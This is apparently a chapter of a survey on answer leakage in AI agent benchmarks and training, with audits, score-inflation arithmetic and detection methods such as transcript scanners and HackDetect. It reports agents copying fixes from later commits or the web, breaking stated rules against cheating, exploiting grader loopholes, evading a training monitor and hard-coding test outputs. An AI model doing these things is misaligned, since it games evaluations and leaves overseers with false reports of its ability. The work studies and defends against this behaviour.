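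The 67.0% is a share of passes. The two models passed 51.5% of their 960 combined attempts, and the flagged runs supplied about 34 points of that rate. The leak inflated the score by the full 34 points only if the agents would have failed all of those problems without the paper. Opus 4.8 could solve most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which it had looked up the fix without it, so the true inflation on Frontier Science may also be much lower. The audit may have missed some copying. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, the AI judge caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones.

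The audit flagged nothing in MLS-Bench Lite or in four internal test suites. Those suites appear to belong to Tencent, where several of the researchers work. Private tasks have no published answers for an agent to find, which would help explain the zeros. The rates on four other sets of runs ranged from 1.0% to 9.5%.

For five benchmarks, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious. They flagged 21.7% of the audited runs on SWE-bench Verified, 10.8% on SWE-bench Pro, 9.4% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 7.7% on Terminal-Bench and 5.7% on WildClawBench. The rates among all runs are probably lower, unless the selection missed many cases.

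Cursor's figure for SWE-bench Pro is nearly six times the other audit's, even though both studied Opus 4.8 and Cursor didn't preselect suspicious runs. At least one agent in the other audit could access the web, since it cloned a project's public repository and checked out the files that contained the fix. Each percentage depends on how the audit was run, and differences in prompts, reasoning settings and the rules for flagging a run could all contribute to the gap.

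### Five paired gaps

Shao and colleagues report score inflation of 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, across five cases in which they had a score to compare with. Only three of these cases are observation leaks.

| Case | How the score rose | Gap | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | Agents copied from the source paper | 0.447 | Observation leak |
| Causal discovery | Column order revealed which way causes ran | 0.621 | Observation leak |
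| EdgeBench fluid flow | Error scores revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 | Observation leak |
| EdgeBench loophole | The agent exploited a gap in the evaluation | 0.859 | Grader fault |
| WildClawBench | An empty summary received full marks | 1.00 | Grader fault |

Of the three leaks, the Frontier Science one has the least certain effect on scores. Runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. The reported gap of 0.447 is exactly the difference between these averages, although Shao and colleagues describe it as a comparison on the same tasks without the source. Correct answers tend to resemble the paper however the agent reached them, so some of the gap may come from comparing right answers with wrong ones. Rerunning the agents with the papers blocked would show how much.

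The five gaps can't be averaged into a typical effect. Shao and colleagues could calculate a gap only where they had a comparison score, and researchers are most likely to follow up striking failures. The list also includes a causal-discovery test that Shao and colleagues constructed themselves and two faults that ByteDance caught while building EdgeBench.

A gap on one task can also have little effect on a benchmark's total. If the fluid-flow task had stayed in EdgeBench with its leak, and each of the 134 tasks counted equally, a gap of 0.835 would have raised the overall score by

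$$\frac{0.835}{134} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 percentage points. The same fault in every task would have raised it by 83.5 points.

### Changes in rankings

If a leak raised every model's score equally, the ranking would stay the same. For two models $A$ and $B$, the reported lead is

$$\text{reported lead} = \text{lead without the leak} + (I_A - I_B)$$

where $I_A$ and $I_B$ are their score inflation. A close contest can change hands even if both effects are small, as long as they differ.

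Datacurve found large differences in how often models exploited the leak. The company, which builds training data for coding models, published an audit of SWE-bench Pro in May 2026 when it released a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each and had a language model judge the results. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each took the repair from the commit history in more than 12% of their runs. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was around 1% for Gemini models, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it.

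Datacurve engineer James Shi later gave the same 25% and 18% in a talk, but AI Engineer's write-up, *DeepSWE* (2026), describes them as the share of attempts to recover the repair. VentureBeat's version fits the other numbers better. If 12% of runs make up 25% of passes, Opus 4.6 passed about half its runs, which is close to its published score of 53.4%.

Datacurve's zero for GPT-5.4 didn't hold in the Amazon tests, where the model passed 5.3% of tasks after displaying the exact repair commit, a higher share than any Claude model. Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, on 30 tasks. If a model behaves the same way on every attempt at a task, a behaviour that affects 5.3% of tasks would be absent from a random 30 about one time in five. Datacurve's prompts and tools may also have made GPT-5.4 less likely to look for the fix.

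On DeepSWE, whose tasks have no published solution, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Opus 4.7 with 54%. The models had been much closer together on SWE-bench Pro. The wider gaps can't all be attributed to the leak, because DeepSWE has different tasks that need about five times as much code, and its tests are less likely to reject a correct solution. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in showing that the older benchmark is unreliable. By July 1, Claude Fable 5 led the DeepSWE leaderboard.

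Paired reruns give better evidence, because the tasks and the grader stay the same. In the Amazon tests, Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by 2.9 points on the official containers, which had the leak, and trailed it by 3.1 points once the leak was removed. The exact ranks are less reliable, because each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and the models in seventh to eleventh place finished within about a point of one another. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from third to last, too far for the margin of error to matter much, though it could easily have finished one or two places higher.

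Jain's results for SWE-bench Multilingual cover 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth in the standard harness to last in the strict one, while Opus 4.6 Max lost only 0.3 points and rose from fifteenth to eighth. On Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 led DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner by almost 19 points, but the two tied after the maintainers removed the old commits.

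## Do agents use leaked information, and what do they learn from it?

An exposed answer raises a score only if the agent uses it, and agents differ widely in whether they do. In some experiments, agents saw a file containing the complete solution but did not open it. In others, they searched for a published solution without encouragement. An agent that trains in a leaky environment may also learn habits that persist after the leak is removed.

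### Solutions left in plain sight

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) put a complete solution into every task of three benchmarks and counted how often agents used it. In SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a script called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, notes and calendars through simulated apps, the researchers added a command to the help text and described it as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

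A run counts as a discovery if the file or command appears in the agent's observations, and as an interaction if the agent issues a command that mentions it. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Under the simple inflation model, the predicted gain is the interaction rate times the agent's usual failure rate.

| Benchmark | Discovery | Interaction | Score without solution | Score with solution | Gain in points | Predicted gain |
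|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% | 1.0 | 9.4 |

GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A fine-tuned on terminal tasks also discovered the solution more often than they interacted with it. Across the three models, agents discovered the solution in 79% to 81% of Terminal-Bench runs and interacted with it in 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, they discovered it in over 90% of runs and interacted with it in under 7%.

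The Terminal-Bench gain is little more than half the prediction, largely because a complete solution does not guarantee a pass. When the researchers told the agent to find the file and run it, it interacted with the file in 95% of runs but passed only 81.7%. At most 86% of the runs that used the file can therefore have passed. With that figure in place of the assumed 100%, the predicted gain falls to

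$$0.371 \times (0.86 - 0.445) \approx 0.15$$

or 15 points. The other 4 points or so are harder to explain. Any command that names the file counts as an interaction, so some agents may have looked at the script without following it. They may also have opened it more often on tasks that they could solve anyway.

The shortfall is even larger on SWE-bench Verified, although the file was clearly useful there. A Command A model fine-tuned on software repair interacted with the file in 21.5% of runs and gained 8.6 points. The AppWorld gain is probably due to chance, because gpt-oss-120b called the solution command in only about one run in 200.

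Judging by their written reasoning, agents that found a solution and didn't use it were not refusing to cheat. A language model classified such runs by gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7. It found none in which the agent suspected a trap, and few in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. In over 96% of these runs on SWE-bench, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. Naming the file `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` made no difference.

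Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its interaction rate from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17% on SWE-bench, though the rate stayed near zero on AppWorld. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool to one scaffold reduced interaction on SWE-bench from 16.0% to 8.4%, while the agent completed far more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away instead of looking around first.

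They regard the low rates as a weakness, because a useful agent should notice when a project already contains the code it needs. This weakness also limits score inflation, but it is poor protection because developers have good reason to make their agents more observant. The prompt that produced the most interaction, which told the agent to investigate every file it found, also gave the best score on the unmodified Terminal-Bench.

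A leak can even lower an agent's score. When gpt-oss-120b had access to an encrypted solution and a note explaining how to decrypt it, it scored 37.9%, which is less than it scored with no solution.

### Agents that go looking for answers

The security company Dreadnode found much more determined use of outside answers. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, all with web search, on 23 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark with solutions on the public web. AI judges, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked the transcripts for cheating, which included searching for a published solution and looking for the answer in the sandbox.

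With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no tasks, cheated at least once. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, and again with a stricter instruction that included a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure.

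| Instruction | Tasks with a cheating attempt | All passes | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Standard (21 models) | 18.6% | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Strict | 8.5% | 185 | 174 | 11 |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, but their other results suggest that the inflation was smaller. Although the strict instruction removed 67 of the 78 passes with cheating, total passes fell by only 25, or about 5 percentage points. Even if the remaining 11 also depended on cheating, the inflation would be about 7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with no instruction, 11 of them with cheating, and then passed 20 without cheating under the standard instruction, so it evidently hadn't needed most of the answers it looked for. The audit judged searches by their intent, so some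 may also have found nothing useful.

This is weaker evidence than a rerun with the leaks closed, because an instruction can change how an agent works in other ways. For example, Opus 4.8 passed only 14 tasks under the strict version, though it did not cheat in either case. Each model also attempted each task only once per condition.

Eight models still had passes that involved cheating under the strict version of the instructions. Searches for published solutions fell from 161 runs to 25, but attempts to find the answer inside the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

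The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Dreadnode's 33% is close to the 37% of Terminal-Bench runs in which gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution, so it contrasts mainly with the results on SWE-bench and AppWorld. In those two benchmarks, the agents came across a solution while following their own plan, whereas Dreadnode's agents were deliberately searching for one and ready to use it. The tasks also differ, since people routinely publish solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, but an agent arranging someone's calendar has no reason to expect a command that completes the task.

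Dreadnode's models were mostly newer and stronger, but strength alone does not explain the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between solving tasks and cheating on them. Neither study tested the other's models or tasks, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

Agents also look for answers more often when they are stuck. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine coding models 20 repair tasks from large open-source projects, with no network access and no later commits to find. Eight looked for the fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled and rarely on the easier tasks.

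Opus 4.8 was the exception, and Gui concludes that the problem no longer affects recent Claude models, but other results contradict this. Opus 4.8 cheated or tried to cheat on 65% of Dreadnode's tasks before it was given an instruction, more than any other model, and it copied the published fix in most of Cursor's runs. Gui's agents could only read files and propose a plan, so the model's behaviour may depend heavily on the harness.

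### A puzzle that took longer with perfect information

An agent may also read accurate information and fail to benefit from it. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), OpenAI's o1 directed a robot arm to open a mechanical puzzle. The puzzle has four moving parts, each with two positions, and whether one part can move depends on the others. The model had to discover these dependencies within 20 moves. After each move, it received a camera image, an image with depth data, or an exact list of the parts' positions.

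The agent opened the puzzle in 80% of trials with each of the three kinds of observation. It reached that rate after 11 moves with camera images and 15 with the exact list. Yet it misread the result of a move about 22% of the time from images, compared with 5% from the list. There were only ten trials of each kind, so the difference in speed could be chance.

A simulation produced a stronger effect. Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o the positions as text but sometimes reported the wrong result for a move. The model succeeded in 23% of trials with accurate reports and in about 66% when 40% of the reports were wrong. The errors seem to have helped by breaking up loops in which the model repeated the same moves. Both models are old, and a stronger one might not get stuck in such loops. The list gave the puzzle's current state and not its solution, so the result is weak evidence about leaked answers.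 It is still a reason not to assume that revealing more of the hidden state always raises a score.

### How training rewards a leak

During an evaluation, a leak affects one run. During reinforcement learning it can change the model, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" based on how its reward compares with the others:

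$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model tries a hard refund case eight times. Two attempts copy the leaked `expected_decision` and pass, while six work from the policy and fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each copied attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training encourages the model to look for the field and discourages everything it did in the other six attempts, including the steps it got right. If the case is easy and all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Models should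 therefore learn to use leaks fastest on hard tasks, where attempts without the leaked answer rarely succeed.

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team removed stored GitHub addresses, branches and tags from its training tasks. But as the model became more capable in the later stages of reinforcement learning, it found new ways to recover the fixes, often over the network. The team then blocked commands that tried to reach a code repository, and found through manual checks that this effectively ended the behaviour.

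The block covered network access, but a model can also find a fix in local files. In the Amazon tests, Qwen3-Coder Next relied heavily on later commits, though it is unclear where it learned to do this.

Other developers describe similar behaviour. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracks how often a Qwen3-32B model searched for later commits while training in containers that still had them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training can reinforce such behaviour and raise scores without improving the model's work. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models recovered existing code from the environment in both training and evaluation runs. These reports show that models take shortcuts during training, but they don't establish how much of this behaviour was present before that training began.

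Some training makes agents less likely to use leaked information. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A on successful runs from different sets of tasks. The model used the AppWorld solution command in 3.7% of runs after training on AppWorld, compared with 6.3% after training on a broader set of terminal tasks. The researchers suggest that tool results in such training examples always fit the agent's plan, so the model never learns to respond to unexpected results.

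### Do agents trained on leaks fail without them?

Roitman's textbook claims that agents trained on leaked information fail badly once it is gone. This is plausible, because if every training record includes `expected_decision`, a refund agent can earn full reward without learning to apply the shop's refund policy. In a real shop, the agent wouldn't have that field and wouldn't know how to apply the policy. But a model that could already handle refunds before this training might still manage without the field.

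A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the leak and one without, and then evaluate both without it. No published study appears to have done this for observation leaks in agents.

In the closest experiment, *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 coding tasks with known loopholes. One copy trained on the faulty tasks throughout. For another, an automatic system repaired loopholes during training as the model exploited them. The researchers then tested the models on 120 new tasks and used a separate check to count only real solutions.

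| Model | Test runs that exploited a loophole | Real solutions, one attempt | Real solutions, at least one in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Trained on faulty tasks | 83.0% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained with repairs | 0.0% | 19.7% | 46.7% |

Training on the faulty tasks taught the model to exploit loopholes but barely changed its ability to solve tasks. The same amount of training with repairs roughly doubled the number of real solutions. Much of this benefit came from no longer rewarding the shortcuts. Excluding detected exploits from the training updates alone raised the eight-attempt figure to 40.0%. Penalising the model when an AI monitor spotted an exploit in its reasoning and code did not work. The monitor soon caught fewer than 1% of the exploits, and the model later used loopholes in 87% of test runs.

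This supports the claim that rewarding shortcuts can stop a model from learning the task, which is weaker than Roitman's claim. Most of the loopholes were grader faults rather than leaks, and Lu and colleagues had first trained the model on 3,000 examples of exploiting them. The test tasks also had loopholes, and a model that takes a shortcut whenever one is available might solve more tasks if there were none.

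Work on TMax also supports using cleaner training tasks. Yao and colleagues found quality problems in more than 60% of its environments. They trained on fewer than 30% of the environments and increased the gains from reinforcement learning by an average of 106% on one version of Terminal-Bench and 30% on another. But leaks like the exposed `ground_truth.txt` were only one of the problems. The researchers also removed tasks that were too hard and penalised repetitive actions, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of removing leaks.

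Experiments in mathematics show that seeing part of an answer during training can help. *QuestA* (2025) trained a small model with partial solutions in the prompts and tested it without them. The model averaged 63.3% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 60.4% after the same training without hints. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it, but a hint can make some attempts succeed.

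A hint must leave the model something to work out. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a hint may produce correct attempts just by making the problem much easier, without teaching anything that remains useful once the hint is gone. Withdrawing hints gradually seems to help. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), this gave an average score of 62.6, compared with 60.8 when hints stayed throughout training. An agent learns much less from a leaked final answer than from a partial solution, because it can copy the answer without solving the problem.

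An agent can also keep the habit of looking for answers and still be able to do the work. Gui believes that the models in the sealed environment had learned this habit from leaky training tasks, but did not test this with a training experiment. On a developer's own computer, similar searches could reach unrelated projects and stored passwords.

Using leaked information may also affect how agents behave more widely. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others in which models that learned reward hacking in coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. That study concerns reward hacking in general, so it doesn't establish that reading leaked answers has the same effect.

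### Teachers that can see the answer

Developers sometimes deliberately use hidden information in training, but show it only to a teacher model. In LEAP, a method from *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a student agent attempts tasks using only its ordinary observations. A teacher that also sees the hidden information suggests better actions, and the student trains on these corrections. Because the student never sees the hidden information, it can't learn to look for it in a file or tool result.

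The method worked well on several agent benchmarks. It achieved a 91.8% success rate on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, compared with 65.7% for an agent trained only to imitate demonstrations. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rates were 61.8% and 29.4%, respectively.

A teacher can still give advice that the student has no way to follow. Suppose the student learns to match the teacher's choices as closely as possible. The teacher chooses action $a$ using the history $h$ and the hidden information $z$, but the student has only $h$. The closest match is then an average over everything that $z$ might be:

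$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid h, z)$$

Suppose 70% of customers at the refund desk are entitled to a refund, and the teacher announces the right decision before anyone has asked what is wrong with the kettle. The student can't tell the cases apart, so it learns to approve 70% of them at random. It is then right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, compared with 70% if it approved every request. If the teacher instead recommends asking about the fault and checking the policy, the student can follow the advice in every case. LEAP therefore balances the teacher's use of hidden information against what the student can realistically do without it.

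*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related methods, gives a similar rule, that hidden information is safe to teach from if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorise it. A student may also start to act as though it had seen what only its teacher saw. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) checked for this on τ-bench and found that the share of runs revealing such information did not grow during training.

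The benefit may not always come from the hidden information. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained small Qwen3 models on science and mathematics problems, each with a copy of itself as the teacher. Giving the teacher the correct reference did not consistently improve the students. Their predictions moved more towards the way the original model reasoned than towards what the reference added.

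## How is leakage detected?

Evaluators can tell from a benchmark's code whether an answer is within the agent's reach, but they need a transcript to see whether an agent read it. The transcript often doesn't show whether the agent needed the answer. Paired reruns, with and without the leaked answer, do show this, but they are expensive, so evaluators usually start with cheaper checks, some of which don't need an agent.

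### Reading the code

Three items in the checklist by Zhu and colleagues help a reviewer find leaks. The harness should clear all data left by one run before the next begins, the agent should have no access to the ground truth, and the implementation should have no loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the task. To find loopholes, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking trial runs for odd results. For example, if agents pass only the difficult tasks, those tasks may contain shortcuts.

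Checking only file permissions would miss answers held in memory. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing programs for graphics processors, left the reference answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could get them by reading past the end of its own data.

Other leaks are visible in the benchmark's repository. In their BenchJack audit, Wang and colleagues found a public file with all 5,000 questions and answers for the graph-reasoning part of NetArena. An agent that can read the repository can find its question in the file and copy the answer.

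A leakage check that finds nothing may be broken. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark of whether computer-use agents notice harm that only becomes clear across several screens, therefore tests its own checks. Each task has a harmful version and a harmless one. One check rejects a task if any file the agent's browser can open reveals which version it is, what the danger is or how the grader works. The designers wrote 50 tests that insert a fault and confirm that the right check catches it. They also had an AI model review the tasks with ten broken copies mixed in, and it caught nine of them. Some of the copies had leaks, such as an item page that revealed the harm.

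### Searching for the answer

A program can also search for the reference answer in everything the agent can read. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the relevant files in a code repository, searched for exact copies of the correct file path, the repair and the repair's commit number. It found none, and claims only to have excluded direct leaks of this kind.

Such searches raise many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) runs each task once before any scored run, then searches the files, the model's calls and the event log for signs of a leak. Across seven tasks, the search produced 348 hits. A person read each one in context and found no real leaks. Some hits came from agents using the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had invented.

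At the refund desk, a search for "64.00" would flag every run, because the kettle's price is a legitimate part of the order record. It would miss the answer if the record gave it as "6400" cents, "the full price" or "NjQuMDA=", which is 64.00 in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. It would also miss leaks in which the answer never appears as text, such as columns listed in causal order.

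Replacing the stored answer with a wrong one catches encoded copies, because they change along with the original, but it doesn't catch a hint that a designer typed into the task by hand.

An undetected leak can change the result of an experiment. Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested how agents recover when a recipe service rejects their request. Some agents got a plain-English diagnosis, such as that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine, while others also got the exact change to make. In an early version, the two groups did about equally well, which suggested that the extra detail was useless. But some of the plain-English diagnoses also contained the fix. After an audit removed these leaks, providing the exact change raised task completion by 37 to 40 percentage points for agents using two Anthropic models. Canedo and Chethan published the audit as a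 script that developers can run automatically whenever they change the code.

### Giving a weak solver the tool's output

An evaluator can look for leaks that a text search would miss by having a weak model answer each question twice, once with the tool's output and once without. If the output contains the answer in any readable form, even a weak model should do much better with it.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, used this test on a small model they had trained to ask stronger models for missing knowledge. The stronger model sees only the small model's query and is told not to give a final answer. The system also rejects any query that repeats a run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) from the original problem. But the small model could still paraphrase the problem, and the stronger model could still reply with something close to the answer.

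Lee and colleagues ran the small model eight times on each of 100 hard problems. They kept the first successful reply from every run in which the model asked for help, which gave them 692 observations covering 98 problems. The weak solver, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, answered 10.20% of the problems correctly from the question alone and 12.16% with the reply added, a gain equivalent to about two of the 98 problems. They conclude that leaked answers are not the main reason asking for help works.

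If accuracy had jumped to 80%, most of the tool's replies would have contained the answer or something very close to it, because a model that can't reason at length has few other ways to improve that much. Someone would still have to read the replies, because some questions depend on a single fact and the tool may be meant to supply it.

A small gain is weaker evidence, since the solver may not be capable enough to recognise a clue. In other experiments by Lee and colleagues, larger models generally made better use of relevant hints than smaller ones, so a more capable agent might exploit a reply that Qwen3-4B could not. An evaluator can test the solver by planting the real answer in some outputs, first openly and then disguised, to see which versions it notices.

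### Agents that do nothing

An even simpler test uses an agent with no ability. The empty agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks is one example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another that repeated each instruction back as its answer and received credit from some graders in a large business benchmark. Such a pass means either that the instruction contains the answer or that the grader is too lenient, and someone has to read the task to find out which.

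An evaluator can also run an agent "blind", with the files and tools but not the question. If it still passes, the environment may be leaking the answer. But if 70% of customers at a refund desk are entitled to a refund, an agent that approves every request gets 70% of the decisions right without any leak. A blind agent's score should therefore raise suspicion only if it exceeds the score from always giving the best fixed answer by more than luck would explain.

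Zarov and colleagues recommend making such tests a permanent part of an environment's code. An empty answer, a constant answer and a program that always fails should each score about zero.

### AI scanners

None of these tests shows what a capable agent does with a leak. That requires examining the transcripts, which people can do by hand if there are few enough. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Aleithan and colleagues checked one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench in 2024 and found leaked solutions in 32.67% of them. But an evaluation can now use 100 million tokens or more on a single task, which is far too much for a person to read.

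Mohl and colleagues therefore tested whether AI models could do the reading. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scanned 1,081 transcripts for access to the ground truth and graded them on the 0-to-3 scale described earlier, where a 2 or 3 counted as a flag. People then checked 333 transcripts. Because real cases were rare, they checked a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole set.

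In the table, sensitivity is the share of real cases the scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts it did not flag.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 62% |
| A flag from either model | 0.75 | 0.80 | 37% |
| Average of both grades, rounded down | 0.39 | 0.96 | 64% |

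The share of flags that are right depends on how common leaks are. If a share $p$ of transcripts have one, and the scanner has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, that share is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 transcripts had a leak, GPT-5.4 would flag 70 of them and 144 (16%) of the 900 clean ones, so only about 33% of its flags would be correct. About 48% of Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct, but it would miss more than half of the leaks. If only 1% of transcripts had a leak, 4% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct.

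The number of flags is therefore a poor estimate of how common leaks are. In the example, GPT-5.4 flags 21% of the transcripts, twice the true rate. Scanners are more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read.

Many false alarms came from scanners treating a normal part of the task as a leak. They flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, where the agent is supposed to break into a system and read protected data. In one τ²-bench conversation, a customer learned which of her orders contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 gave this the highest grade for a leak, but Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewers gave it a 0 because a shop's staff are supposed to tell customers about their own orders.

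The human labels are also imperfect. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a violation, and they may have missed some in long transcripts. They could see the scanners' conclusions while grading, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they are.

### How many transcripts are enough?

If a reviewer reads some transcripts and finds no leak, the leak rate may be zero, or the reviewer may have been unlucky. Let $p$ be the share of transcripts with a leak and $s$ the chance that the reviewer notices one. The chance of reading $n$ transcripts and finding nothing is

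$$(1 - p\,s)^n$$

To rule out a leak rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when $p = 0.05$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.05\,s)}$$

A reviewer who notices 80% of leaks needs 74 transcripts, and one who notices 50% needs 119. Mohl and colleagues round these to about 75 for people and 120 for scanners. They chose 50% as a cautious assumption for scanners, but Sonnet 4.6 noticed only 42% of leaks in their own test, which raises the number to 142.

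The calculation assumes that someone checks every flag, so that false alarms don't count as leaks. It also assumes that the transcripts are independent. If an evaluator runs 40 tasks three times each, a leak in one task can show up in all three of its runs, so the 120 transcripts give less assurance than transcripts from 120 separate tasks would.

A leak rate just under 5% could add almost 5 points to the score if every leak turned a failure into a pass, more than the difference between many leading models. A reviewer who notices 80% of leaks would have to read about 373 transcripts to rule out a leak rate of 1%.

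### Linking a leak to the score

A scanner's flag does not show that the leak affected the score. Shao and colleagues designed their audit method, HackDetect, to check whether it did by looking for evidence of every step from the exposure to the misleading score. HackDetect uses saved copies of the benchmark's rules, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output.

A program flags events that might matter, such as an agent opening a private folder, and records where each one happened. An AI judge, usually GPT-5.5, then examines them one at a time. It can read more of the saved records, but cannot run commands, go online or grade the work again. It decides what the benchmark exposed, how the agent used it and whether the affected work received credit. Finally, the system checks that every event, file and line the judge cites exists, and rejects any citation that fails.

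If the order record at the refund desk had contained `expected_decision`, the audit would need this evidence:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The tool result that contains the field |
| Use | A message or action showing that the agent relied on the field |
| Credit | The refund in the final database, and the grader's pass |

The hardest step here is showing that the agent used the leaked field. The agent may have seen the field but still based its decision on the policy, and its actions would look the same either way. The evidence is much clearer if an agent searches for a solution and then submits an exact copy.

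Looking at each item in context also removes some false alarms. In the Ansible task where Opus 4.8 copied the original repair, the first program had also flagged the agent's use of an environment variable. The judge dismissed this because the agent had used the variable in a test script it wrote.

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on two benchmarks. It agreed with all 21 labels from MLS-Bench, including those for some runs where the agent had read a hidden file but not used it. On the 53 labelled runs from Frontier Science mentioned earlier, 94% of its flags were right (precision), and it caught 76% of the copied solutions (recall).

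HackDetect's precision of 94% on Frontier Science, compared with 39% for the GPT-5.4 scanner, partly reflects the fact that most of the labelled runs were copied. HackDetect wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions, or 17%, which is close to GPT-5.4's 16%. If only 10% of runs were copied, only 34% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. With just 12 genuine solutions, the estimate is unreliable, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. HackDetect's perfect result on MLS-Bench suggests that the rate may be much lower on other tasks.

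### Monitoring thousands of runs

While training Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues had too many transcripts to read closely. They reduced each session to a record of its tool results, rewards and errors, and how it ended, then searched these records for known warning signs, which they call signatures. These included commands that opened the grader's files, searches of later commits, downloads from code-hosting sites, and feedback that resembled a reference answer.

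They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. On a task with a fine-grained score, honest attempts should get many different scores. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best honest result. This was a fault in the grading, but agents that all copy the same leaked answer would form a similar cluster. The method doesn't help with pass-or-fail tasks, where identical scores are normal.

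In the last check, the team rebuilt the submitted work from the top three sessions in each environment, using the agent's recorded edits, and examined what it did. This kind of check can expose a program that only looks up answers. In a task to write a C compiler, one agent ran an existing compiler, gcc, on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. Gcc was in the sandbox because the build needed it. The environment changed the names and spacing in the test programs to catch such tables, but the agent's table still matched all 518 altered programs. The submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate compiler.

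Zarov and colleagues do not report how many leaks these checks missed. A signature detects only behaviour that someone thought to look for, and a leak that gives many agents a modest advantage might not produce a cluster or a top score.

### What transcripts cannot show

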